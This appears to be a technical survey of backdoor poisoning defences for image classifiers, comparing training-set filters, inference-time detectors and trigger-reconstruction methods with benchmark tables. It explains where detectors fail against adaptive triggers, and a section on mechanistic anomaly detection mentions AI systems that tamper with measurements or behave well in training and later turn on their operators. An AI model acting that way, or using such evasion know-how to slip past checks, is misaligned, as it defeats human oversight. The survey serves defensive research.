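| Activation Clustering | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 1.26 | 13.73 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 1.05 | 0.00 / 0.68 |
| Spectral Signatures | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 14.04 / 0.18 | 11.45 / 0.47 | 11.37 / 0.45 | 13.97 / 0.19 | 12.92 / 0.29 |
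| Beatrix | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 1.11 / 9.64 | 0.53 / 10.06 | 75.94 / 11.88 | 0.45 / 8.70 | 64.97 / 10.30 |
| SCAn | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 100.0 / 0.00 | 99.85 / 0.00 | 62.72 / 0.00 | 59.11 / 0.00 | 99.65 / 0.00 |
| AGPD | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 99.90 / 0.16 | 100.0 / 0.05 | 99.77 / 0.12 | 99.89 / 0.04 | 99.89 / 0.04 |
| Spectral Signatures | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 38.9 / 51.2 | 43.8 / 50.7 | 45.6 / 50.5 | 43.6 / 50.7 | – |
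| SPECTRE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 95.3 / 45.0 | 95.3 / 45.0 | 95.1 / 45.0 | 95.0 / 45.0 | – |
| SCAn | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 100.0 / 0.9 | 99.1 / 0.0 | 89.1 / 3.4 | 96.3 / 1.1 | – |
| PSBD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 100.0 / 10.4 | 100.0 / 13.5 | 100.0 / 11.6 | 100.0 / 11.3 | – |
| SPECTRE | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 10% | 52.2 / 49.7 | 52.2 / 49.6 | 52.2 / 49.7 | 52.2 / 49.7 | – |
| PSBD | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 10% | 98.9 / 8.8 | 91.9 / 10.8 | 95.9 / 8.6 | 88.6 / 20.9 | – |

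Activation Clustering found no poisoned images on CIFAR-10, even with the simplest trigger. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high poisoning ratio may be the cause, and another of their experiments supports this. They kept the ratio at 10% but spread the poisoned images over five target classes, so each had roughly 1,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones. Activation Clustering then detected 97.46% of the BadNets images and 99.44% of the SSBA images, with false positive rates below 1%. Both experiments used the same trigger, so the trigger alone can't explain the zeros in the table.

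The rates for Spectral Signatures depend heavily on a quota. In BackdoorBench, the method flags the top 15% of scores. For a target class of 9,500 images that is 1,425 images, so even a perfect ranking would catch only 28.5% of the 5,000 poisoned ones. Blended and SSBA come very close to this ceiling. For Blended, about 1,400 of the flagged images were poisoned and only about 20 were clean, so the low TPR comes from the quota and not from poor ranking. On WaNet and Input-aware, more than nine in ten flagged images were clean, although about half the class was poisoned, which means the method tended to score clean images higher than poisoned ones. The same happened with Blended on Tiny ImageNet, where the clean images were the outliers and the method flagged about 420 of the 450 in the target class.

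Li and colleagues' rates for Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE fit a different quota, the removal of half of every class. On CIFAR-10, half of the target class is 4,750 images, equal to 95% of the number of poisoned images, and half of the other nine classes is 20,250 images, or 45% of the clean ones. SPECTRE's true and false positive rates match these percentages almost exactly, so it flagged almost only poisoned images within the target class, and nearly all of its false positives came from the other nine classes. On Tiny ImageNet, the same quota limits the TPR to about 52%, and SPECTRE reached that limit too. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one for a defender who would lose half the dataset, but the features did separate poisoned from clean images within the target class. The defender didn't know which class was the target or how many images to remove.

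SCAn does much better because it identifies the target class first. Its rates are also the most credible here, because neither team that tested it invented it, and their CIFAR-10 TPRs are within four points of each other on every trigger both tested. Both teams' CIFAR-10 results show SCAn doing worst on WaNet. Li and colleagues' version of WaNet only poisons the data, adding two correctly labelled warped images for every poisoned one, whereas in BackdoorBench's version the attacker also controls training. SCAn's TPR is similar on both, so the attacker's control over training is probably not what makes WaNet harder to detect.

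Beatrix doesn't show the expected advantage with sample-specific triggers. On CIFAR-10 it catches most BadNets images and almost none from WaNet or Input-aware, while on Tiny ImageNet it catches a larger share of WaNet and Input-aware images than of BadNets images. Its false positive rate is near 10% in almost every case, so a true positive rate of 1% is worse than flagging images at random.

AGPD and PSBD have the most even rates across triggers, as their designs would suggest. But these are their inventors' own results, and all five members of the AGPD team also worked on BackdoorBench. AGPD's main advantage over PSBD is its lower FPR. On CIFAR-10 it discards at most about 500 of the 45,000 clean images, while PSBD discards between 4,700 and 6,100, a loss that is even harder to justify when few images are poisoned. PSBD's weakest result is on SSBA with Tiny ImageNet, where it misses 11%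 of the poisoned images. Li and colleagues suspect that the temporary model had not learned to extract features well enough, since its clean accuracy was only 45.5%, compared with 61.5% for a clean model.

Attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to blur the separation in feature space lower most of these rates. Developers of the later detectors say their signals don't depend on that separation. Against one such attack, Adap-Blend, AGPD caught 89.32% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images with an FPR of 0.33%, while Beatrix caught 4.62%. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, PSBD caught 98.2% with an FPR of 18.4%, while SCAn caught none. Blurring the features does not always defeat feature-based detectors, however, since SCAn caught 99.16% in Yuan and colleagues' test, where the ratio was 10% and the attack worked on only 66% of triggered images.

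Li and colleagues also tested PSBD against an attacker who knows about it and trains the model to keep PSU low on clean images. The TPR stayed above 96%. This is limited evidence that PSBD can withstand such an attacker, because in their scenario the defender trains the temporary model and the attacker can't change how it is trained.

### Recovering a fixed pattern

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* describes VBD, a method that needs no clean images. VBD tries to reconstruct the trigger and then searches the training set for it. It relies on the fact that a fixed pattern makes pixels vary less from image to image. Blending an image x with a pattern p at weight α gives (1 − α)x + αp. Since p is the same in every poisoned image, each pixel's variance falls to (1 − α)² of its original value. This is zero for an opaque patch and 25% at a weight of 0.5, but still 64% at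 BackdoorBench's weight of 0.2.

VBD has these steps:

1. Train a network with only one or two convolutional layers. It should learn a simple trigger easily and ordinary objects badly.
2. In each class, take the 20 correctly labelled images with the highest confidence as suspects.
3. Find the pixel that most affects the network's decision on the suspects. If its influence is distributed differently among the least confident images of the class, treat the class as possibly poisoned.
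4. Keep the pixels that have a strong influence and a low variance among the suspects. Their average gives the candidate pattern.
5. Paste the pattern onto images from other classes, and discard it if the network doesn't switch to the suspected label.
6. Train a small classifier to recognise the pattern at random blending weights, and use it to search the training set.

VBD should work best on strong, fixed triggers. WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware have no common pattern for it to recover, and VBD's inventors tested it only on fixed patterns. They used BackdoorBench with a poisoning ratio of 10% and reported F1 instead of TPR and FPR. On CIFAR-10, VBD's mean F1 over six triggers rose from 93.34% at a blending weight of 0.1 to 96.85% at 0.2 and 98.68% at 0.5. SCAn's was within one percentage point of VBD's at every weight. VBD had a clearer lead on Tiny ImageNet, scoring 83.12%, 93.62% and 98.05%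 at the same weights, against SCAn's 75.80%, 84.58% and 92.31%.

Most of these triggers differ from the Blended attack discussed elsewhere in this report. Four of the six were squares or grids of 3×3 pixels, and only one, a cartoon cat, spanned the whole image, so the averages mainly reflect results on faint patches.

VBD can also find several target classes at once, but only if the trigger is strong. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker gives triggered images from each class the label of the next class. With opaque patches, VBD had a mean F1 of 93.63% on CIFAR-10, while SCAn scored zero, as expected when every class is poisoned. On Tiny ImageNet, with the trigger blended in at a weight of 0.1, VBD also scored zero, and AGPD scored highest, at 20.81%.

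These experiments also test AGPD independently, and the results are less consistent than those Yuan and colleagues report for their method. With an opaque 3×3 white square, AGPD's mean F1 was 93.66% on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.65% that Yuan and colleagues report for BadNets. On Tiny ImageNet it was 59.19%, with a standard deviation of 54 points over five runs. This suggests that AGPD found nearly all the poisoned images in some runs and almost none in others, perhaps because it sometimes failed to identify the target class. Yuan and colleagues report 99.24% for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, but BackdoorBench uses a larger patch there.

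### Filtering and retraining

The 2022 edition of BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a backdoor remains after a defender removes the images flagged by Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures and retrains the model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, as the poisoning ratio rises from 5% to 10%.

| Trigger | No defence | After Activation Clustering | After Spectral Signatures |
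|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74 → 95.03 | 75.61 → 86.23 | 69.40 → 92.41 |
| Blended | 99.61 → 99.92 | 98.93 → 99.72 | 99.42 → 99.84 |
| WaNet | 85.50 → 89.73 | 88.72 → 96.80 | 83.84 → 90.17 |
| SSBA | 94.91 → 97.86 | 92.64 → 96.23 | 93.19 → 90.50 |
| Input-aware | 90.20 → 98.26 | 92.20 → 88.62 | 83.81 → 90.43 |

Neither method removed any of the backdoors. The best result was for Spectral Signatures on BadNets at a 5% poisoning ratio, where the trigger still worked on 69% of images. ASR after retraining rose with the ratio in eight of the ten cases. In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues again found that ASR after these two defences mostly rises with the ratio, and explained that the filters are likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more to find.

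The quota in Spectral Signatures makes this almost inevitable. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, the CIFAR-10 target class has 7,250 images, of which 2,500 are poisoned. Removing 15% of the class leaves at least 1,412 poisoned images. At a ratio of 10%, at least 3,575 remain, or about 7% of the filtered training set. Missed images are only part of the explanation, though, because ASR without any defence also rose for all five triggers.

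Filtering can strengthen a backdoor. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, the WaNet trigger worked on 96.80% of images after Activation Clustering, up from 89.73% with no defence. In Yuan and colleagues' test of the same attack at the same ratio, every image that Activation Clustering flagged was clean, so removing them would have increased the share of poisoned images in the training set.

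## Flagging triggered images when the model is in use

A defender filtering a training set can compare thousands of images, but once the model is in use, the defender must judge each incoming image alone, often in a fraction of a second. Most detectors for this task disturb the image or the model and check whether the predicted label stays the same. They assume that a trigger influences the model's prediction more strongly than an ordinary object does. This is usually true of an opaque patch, but a warp is much easier to disturb.

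### Superimposing other images

Suppose a digit classifier has a backdoor that makes it read any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. If the defender superimposes a 5, a 3 or a 0 on a clean 8, the prediction changes with the added digit. If the 8 carries the square, the prediction stays at 7. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this difference into a test:

1. Superimpose 100 clean images, one at a time, on the incoming image.
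2. For each blend, calculate the entropy of the model's output, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and high when it spreads its probability over many classes.
3. Average the 100 entropies and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. For an FPR of 1%, it goes at the first percentile of their entropies.

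The formula for the score measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes. A model that confidently predicted a different digit every time would also score zero. STRIP therefore works only if the model is uncertain about blends made from clean images.

At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 98.15% of digit images with a nine-pixel square. It also separated clean images from images with a Hello Kitty overlay at a weight of 0.3, but only narrowly, since the lowest entropy of a clean image was 0.0035 and the highest of a triggered image was 0.0024.

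Other triggers survive the blending less well than a white patch, which keeps a brightness of at least 127 over any background when both images get half the weight. The same blend reduces the weight of the cartoon in BackdoorBench's Blended attack from 0.2 to 0.1. With WaNet, half of the blend's content is unwarped, and the attack trains the network to ignore inexact warps. The texture of the second image can hide SSBA's faint pixel changes.

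Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 in *SCALE-UP*. STRIP was nearly perfect on BadNets, which uses a patch trigger, with an AUROC of 0.989, but no better than guessing on WaNet (0.475) and SSBA (0.498). Its average over the paper's six attacks was 0.758, which on its own would suggest a mediocre detector.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that triggered images tend to have higher entropy than clean ones, and changing the threshold can't fix this. *MISA* (2021) describes the same reversal on GTSRB for triggers in the main part of the image, where the blends no longer resemble anything the model has learned.

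An attacker can also limit the trigger to certain source classes. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that worked on 98.2% of triggered images from seven classes, but on fewer than 20% of those from the two other classes they tested. They concluded that STRIP seems ineffective here unless the defender already has some triggered images to learn from.

### Scaling pixels or parameters

SCALE-UP makes five copies of an image by multiplying all its pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at full brightness. Its score is the share of copies that the model gives the same label as the original image, and a high score counts as suspicious. The defender needs only the predicted labels, so the test also works on a model behind a web interface.

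Guo and colleagues observed that clean images lost their original labels as their pixels grew brighter, while images with a BadNets or SSBA trigger mostly kept theirs. They also give a proof, but it treats the network as a simpler kind of model and assumes that the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, clean images outnumber poisoned ones nine to one. The proof therefore does little to predict how SCALE-UP's results change with the ratio, which Abad and colleagues measured.

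Because brightness is capped, the test's result should depend on the picture. Multiplying by 3 turns every value above 85 white. A white patch keeps its outline in a dark corner but disappears against a bright sky. A warp shows mainly at edges, so it is lost wherever both sides of an edge turn white. Scaling also erases SSBA's pixel changes in bright areas, but makes them larger in dark areas.

Images from some classes also keep their labels more often than images from others, even without a trigger, which causes false alarms. A defender with a few clean images per class can correct for this by comparing each image's score with the usual score for its predicted class.

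IBD-PSC scales up the network's parameters and leaves the image unchanged. The network's predictions should again change sooner for clean images than for triggered ones. A warp or a hidden string reaches the network intact, so detection should depend less on the trigger's appearance and more on how strongly the network has learned it, as with PSBD's dropout test for training images.

### Uneven robustness to corruption

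TeCo corrupts the image in several ways, such as blur, noise and compression, and increases the severity of each until the model's predicted label changes. For a clean image, the label should change at a similar severity for each corruption. For a triggered image, the severity should vary more, because some corruptions destroy the trigger and others barely affect it. A small patch, for example, may survive a change in brightness but not a strong blur.

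TeCo can miss a faint trigger if the trigger is fragile. If almost any corruption breaks a warp at low severity, the results are even across corruptions and the image looks clean. SSBA's string should be vulnerable to blur and compression but less so to a uniform change in brightness, so it is more likely to produce the uneven results that TeCo relies on.

### A guaranteed false positive rate

These detectors all produce a score and leave the defender to choose a threshold. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, treated the choice as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the incoming image comes from the same distribution as the defender's clean images. To keep the FPR at or below α, the defender scores n clean images and picks the threshold λ at which

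F(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where F(λ) is the share of those n images that score below λ, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The rule works with any continuous score, provided that future clean images resemble the n images.

The square root is a safety margin, which equals 0.043 with 1,000 clean images and δ = 5%. To guarantee an FPR of 5%, the defender must therefore set the threshold so high that it flags only 0.7% of those images. Guaranteeing an FPR of 1% takes more than 18,000 clean images. There is no matching guarantee for the TPR, because the defender doesn't know what triggered images look like.

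Xian and colleagues' detector, SCM, scores an image using the network's features, as many training-set detectors do. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the image's features and the average features of clean images, which gives less weight to directions in which clean images vary a lot. The estimate of this variation is unstable with only 1,000 images, so SCM mixes it with a uniform estimate.

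SCM was tested on ten ordinary image attacks, two text attacks and two attacks designed to defeat detectors of this kind. Its false positive rate stayed within its bound on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The table gives AUROC by trigger. The attack that the SCM paper calls "Dynamic" is Input-aware.

| Detector | Tested by | Dataset, model | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SSBA | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
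| STRIP | Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.989 | – | 0.475 | 0.498 | – |
| STRIP | Xian and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| STRIP | Xian and colleagues | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| SCALE-UP | Xian and colleagues | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.86 | – | – | 0.72 | – |
| SCM | Xian and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
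| SCM | Xian and colleagues | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Two teams other than STRIP's inventors found that it works on BadNets and fails on WaNet. Surprisingly, STRIP did better on the sample-specific Input-aware trigger than on the fixed Blended one. Input-aware's conspicuous local pattern probably survives STRIP's blending much as a patch does. The strength of the trigger seems to affect STRIP's performance more than whether the trigger is the same in every image.

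SCM has the most even results, but its inventors reported them. Its AUROC on GTSRB averages 0.92 over the ten image attacks but is only 0.71 on TaCT, whose trigger works only on chosen source classes. The two attacks designed to make clean and triggered features look alike lowered its AUROC on GTSRB to 0.86 and 0.82.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

If the attacker's chosen label is "aeroplane", a model may correctly label a triggered photograph of an aeroplane because of the trigger rather than the wings. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag such outputs, which a model produces for unusual reasons. In Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, the detector has a model and a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour counts as normal, and must decide which untrusted inputs the model handles differently.

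AI safety researchers want such detectors for more serious problems than stickers on road signs. An AI system might tamper with measurements so that a bad result looks good, or behave well in training and turn on its operators once it could succeed. Nobody has a ready supply of models known to do these things, and there is no accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism". Researchers can use backdoored classifiers as a substitute. They planted the trigger and know which images carry it, so they can easily count a detector's hits and false alarms.

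Erik warns that benchmarks with known answers may all be poor proxies for realistic cases. One difference is that an attacker trains a backdoored model to misbehave on triggered examples, whereas a scheming model might misbehave without having done so in training. A defence that relies on traces of that training could work well on backdoors but be useless against scheming.

### Functional attribution

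Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use influence functions, which measure how far a model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters. Researchers usually apply them to find the training images behind a prediction. Keenan and colleagues measure instead how well trusted images account for the prediction on a new one:

1. Start from the trained weights and take 2,000 small random steps. Gradients from some of the trusted images, together with a pull back towards the start, keep the model close to the original.
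2. After each step, record the loss on the remaining trusted images and on the incoming image. Measure every loss against the label that the original model gave, since the true label of the incoming image is unknown.
3. Discard the first 250 steps. For each trusted image, calculate the correlation between its losses and those of the incoming image.
4. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the image if the score is low.

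If some of the steps weaken the part of the network that recognises wings, the losses on all ordinary aeroplanes rise together. A frog with a trigger is also labelled "aeroplane", but the network never used wings to classify it, so its loss changes differently.

The theory behind this doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. Changing the weights in some directions quickly harms predictions on clean images, while changing them in "flat" directions hardly affects those predictions. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact should lie mostly in the flat directions. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a network with about 12,500 parameters and a blended trigger. They needed 208 directions to capture 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, and 1,605 for triggered ones. By their formula, detection works when a ratio exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The experiment supports the theory,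 but the margin is narrow and the network is very small.

The main test used BackdoorBench's PreAct-ResNet18 models with a poisoning ratio of 5%. It compared the proposed method with STRIP, TeCo and five defences that produce a repaired model: ANP, Neural Cleanse (NC), DDE, i-BAU and ABL. The table gives DER for the three triggers that also appear in the tables above. "Mean" averages the correlation over all trusted images. "Class" averages within each class and takes the highest result, and "Agreement" does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. "Batch" examines all incoming images together, so it doesn't suit a defender who must decide on each image as it arrives.

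| Dataset | Trigger | Best of the five repairs | STRIP | TeCo | Mean | Class | Agreement | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.910 (ANP) | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.946 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 0.902 (ANP) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.873 | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA | 0.959 (NC) | 0.937 | 0.677 | 0.938 | 0.913 | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 0.970 (NC) | 0.878 | 0.737 | 0.847 | 0.982 | 0.940 | 0.994 |
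| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 0.944 (NC) | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | SSBA | 0.934 (NC) | 0.958 | 0.785 | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.954 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 0.973 (NC) | 0.503 | 0.542 | 0.996 | 0.704 | 0.860 | 0.997 |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 0.964 (DDE) | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| GTSRB | SSBA | 0.990 (NC) | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.747 | 0.839 | 0.993 |
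| Tiny ImageNet | Blended | 0.931 (ABL) | 0.932 | 0.820 | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.928 | 0.957 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 0.983 (DDE) | 0.711 | 0.778 | 0.926 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SSBA | 0.978 (ABL) | 0.930 | 0.771 | 0.854 | 0.889 | 0.913 | 0.945 |

A flagged triggered image counts as a failed attack, and a flagged clean image as an error. As with repaired models, a defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a useless one can score about 0.71 on Tiny ImageNet, in this case by flagging every image. STRIP and TeCo both score 0.5 on WaNet with CIFAR-10, and STRIP's 0.711 on WaNet with Tiny ImageNet is no evidence that it detected anything.

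The attack's success rate caps the score. In the 2022 edition of BackdoorBench, WaNet at this ratio worked on 85.5% of CIFAR-10 images. If the model tested here was similar, even perfect detection would score only 0.93. The new method's results on WaNet are thus better than they look next to its results on Blended.

Over all 25 combinations of dataset and trigger, the new method averaged 0.928 in its Agreement version and 0.972 in its Batch version. Among the older methods, STRIP averaged highest at 0.833, followed by ANP at 0.800, DDE at 0.784, i-BAU at 0.782, Neural Cleanse at 0.773, TeCo at 0.758 and ABL at 0.669. STRIP averaged 0.58 on WaNet but 0.96 on SSBA, where it beat the Agreement version's 0.89. Across WaNet, SSBA and Blended, most of the new method's advantage over STRIP comes from WaNet and Blended.

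STRIP's near-perfect detection of SSBA also contradicts the AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, that Guo and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Differences in the models, the poisoned images or STRIP's blending weight may explain the gap between the two papers.

The new method's average scores also hide failures. On Tiny ImageNet, the Class version averaged 0.831 over six triggers but scored 0.500 on Bpp, an attack that coarsens an image's colours. On Blended, the Mean version did much better than the Class version on GTSRB but much worse on CIFAR-100. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which version to use.

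Keenan and colleagues left out BadNets because they couldn't reproduce its published success rate, and Input-aware because files needed to recreate its images were missing. The results therefore cover neither the standard patch nor the sample-specific trigger with the most visible pattern. The results also exclude triggered images that already belong to the target class. This means they include no cases where the model gives a correct label for the wrong reason, which are the cases that distinguish mechanistic anomaly detection from ordinary error-spotting.

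The comparison also favours the detectors. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest DER for each detector, which requires knowing which images carry the trigger, but ran the five repairs with default settings. In practice, a defender could set the threshold using Xian and colleagues' rule and a separate batch of clean images, but the TPR could be lower than these scores imply.

AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. For Blended on CIFAR-10, it was 0.984 for the Mean version, 0.997 for Class and 0.968 for Agreement. The Class version still reached 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But the trusted images must be clean. When 5% of them carried the same trigger, the Class version's AUROC fell to 0.878.

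The method takes about 120 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor, compared with 3 for STRIP and 64 for TeCo. Using 250 steps instead of 2,000 cuts the time to about 15 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy. The defender needs the model's weights, so the method cannot be used on a model available only through a web interface.

### Removing suspicious regions

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, assume that the defender can only send images to the model and read its predictions. Their method, TRIM, also needs no clean images. It uses a separate segmentation model to divide the image into regions and ignores any region above a size limit, by default a quarter of the image. It then paints over each remaining region in turn, filling it in from its surroundings, and queries the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then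 paints over all suspicious regions in the original image and takes the classifier's new label.

The paper that introduced it mostly reports how often the attack still works after this repair. It gives an FPR for some triggers but no AUROC. The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a poisoning ratio of 10%. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Trigger | ASR before → after | C-Acc before → after | FPR |
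|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.17 → 3.30 | 91.29 → 87.22 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 100.00 → 6.13 | 90.98 → 87.87 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Two separate triggers | 91.56 → 3.45 | 89.73 → 84.13 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distributed over several places | 88.21 → 2.03 | 86.45 → 84.56 | 2.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 98.12 → 16.34 | 90.56 → 86.03 | 5.06 |
| ImageNet-10 | BadNets | 96.03 → 5.98 | 85.12 → 78.68 | – |
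| ImageNet-10 | Blended | 99.97 → 6.12 | 83.26 → 77.12 | – |
| ImageNet-10 | VSSC (visible, sample-specific) | 91.61 → 5.13 | 84.17 → 78.73 | 6.19 |

Input-aware was the hardest trigger to remove, with an ASR of 16.34% after the repair, compared with 21.60% for the best of the three rival defences. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that Input-aware patterns are harder to isolate and less likely to match triggers that TRIM has stored from earlier images. VSSC triggers also vary between images, but TRIM removed them about as well as a patch trigger, so this variation can't be the whole explanation.

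TRIM's average result on ImageNet-10 makes it look better than it is. The mean attack success rate over five attacks fell from 78.45% to 5.06%, but one of the five, Dynamic, succeeded on only 10.46% of images before any defence. That is close to chance with ten classes, so TRIM had little to remove in that case.

Despite the paper's title, these results provide little evidence about triggers that cover the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a trigger size of 3×3 pixels for their main comparison, apparently including Blended, and did not test WaNet or SSBA. A warp or a full-image overlay has no small region for TRIM to paint over. Raising the limit on the size of that region would not help much, because TRIM would then start to erase objects that the classifier needs. In a test on ImageNet-10, raising the limit from 30% of the image to 100% increased the ASR after the repair from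 3.0% to 10.6%, and the share of clean images with visual artefacts from 1.6% to 4.5%.

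## Telling a backdoored model from a clean one

Most detectors of backdoored models have no triggered image to examine, so they try to produce a trigger. They search for a change to ordinary images that makes the model assign all of them to one class. If such a change is much easier to find for one class than for the others, the model probably has a backdoor, and that class is probably its target.

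### Reconstructing a trigger

Bolun Wang and colleagues published the standard method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It uses the formula of the patch attack, x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, but here the defender has to find the mask m and the pattern p:

1. Choose a class t, and start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to clean images from the other classes. Adjust both by gradient descent to minimise L(f(x'), t) + λ‖m‖₁, where L is the model's error if t were the correct label, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how much a small mask matters.
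3. Repeat for every class and record the size of each final mask.
4. Find the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. Divide each class's distance from the median by 1.4826 × MAD. Flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and the result exceeds 2.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 9, 45, 50, 55, 58, 62, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 60 and the MAD is 10, so the class with the smallest mask scores 51 / 14.8 = 3.4, and Neural Cleanse flags it. No other class scores above 1.4.

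On CIFAR-10, a search for a small change that makes the model call a frog an aeroplane could find BackdoorBench's BadNets trigger, since a mask over the trigger's nine pixels reproduces the attack exactly. In a clean model, the search normally has to change much more of the image.

The formula can also reproduce the Blended trigger, with a mask of 0.2 at every pixel. But that mask has a size of 0.2 × 1,024 = 205, more than any clean class needs in the example, so Neural Cleanse would flag the target only if a small part of the cartoon were enough to set off the backdoor. The formula cannot reproduce a warp exactly, because a warp moves what is already in the picture, while the formula mixes the same pattern into every picture. The search can still succeed if the network has learned something simpler than the warp, as Nguyen and Tran's first WaNet networks had. Input-aware triggers should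 also be hard to find, since each pattern is meant to work on only one image.

### Natural backdoors and unlucky seeds

Clean models can have natural backdoors, which are small patterns that send most images to one class although nobody planted them. A class with a simple, distinctive feature is likely to have one. If only one kind of road sign has a thick diagonal bar, pasting a bar onto other signs may be enough to change their labels. If the smallest mask in the example above had a size of 28 instead of 9, its class would score 2.2, and Neural Cleanse would report a backdoor in a clean model.

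The alarm is partly right, because the pattern works and an attacker who found it could use it. But a defender who concludes from the alarm that the supplier tampered with the model would be wrong.

The result also depends on how well each search goes. If the search for a real target stalls at a mask of 32, that class scores only 1.9 and the backdoored model passes. Wu and colleagues repeated the detection step with five random seeds for BackdoorBench and found it very unstable, so one run of Neural Cleanse is weak evidence that a model is backdoored or that it is clean.

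### Searching without a small mask

PT-RED replaces the mask with a pattern that it adds to the image, and looks for the smallest one that moves most images from one class to another. This should work well for faint triggers that cover the whole image. An opaque patch should be harder to find because it changes a few pixels by a large amount.

Other methods make fewer assumptions about how the attacker inserted the trigger. Unicorn trains an image-to-image network to imitate the attacker's operation, and flags the model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger for any class works on more than 90% of images. BTI-DBF identifies the internal features that the model needs to classify clean images. It then trains a generator that preserves those features and changes the rest, which should push images towards the target class. BAN adds adversarial noise to the network's neurons to expose the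 backdoor. DISTIL needs no clean images and generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model guided by the suspect classifier.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that Unicorn, BTI-DBF and BAN generally search for a set of backdoor neurons. A feature in a transformer need not correspond to particular neurons, so these methods may be searching for the wrong thing.

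MMBD adjusts an artificial input until the model's score for one class exceeds its next-highest score by as much as possible, and repeats this for every class. In a backdoored model, the target class should have the largest margin, on the theory that the model overfits to its trigger whatever the trigger looks like. MMBD doesn't reconstruct the trigger and needs no clean images.

The drawback of a more flexible search is that it may find a trigger for some class in any model, even a clean one.

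### Suppressing a class's own features

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) attributes both false alarms and missed backdoors to detectors that measure the effect of a trigger together with the effect of a class's own distinctive features. Either can make a class easy to reach. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) tries to remove the contribution of the class's own features.

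In a linear classifier, for example, the weights for a clean class are a combination of its training examples. If the search can only move at right angles to those examples, it can score at most zero for a clean class. The weights for the target class also include a contribution from triggered images of other classes. Part of that contribution is at right angles to the target class's own examples, so the search can still reach a positive score for the target class.

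Real networks are not linear, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict rule. They use a few clean images of each class, usually ten, to learn which features in the last convolutional layer the model needs to recognise that class. The penalty, added during the search, grows with the cosine similarity between the candidate's features and those of the class. The penalty works with several existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MMBD.

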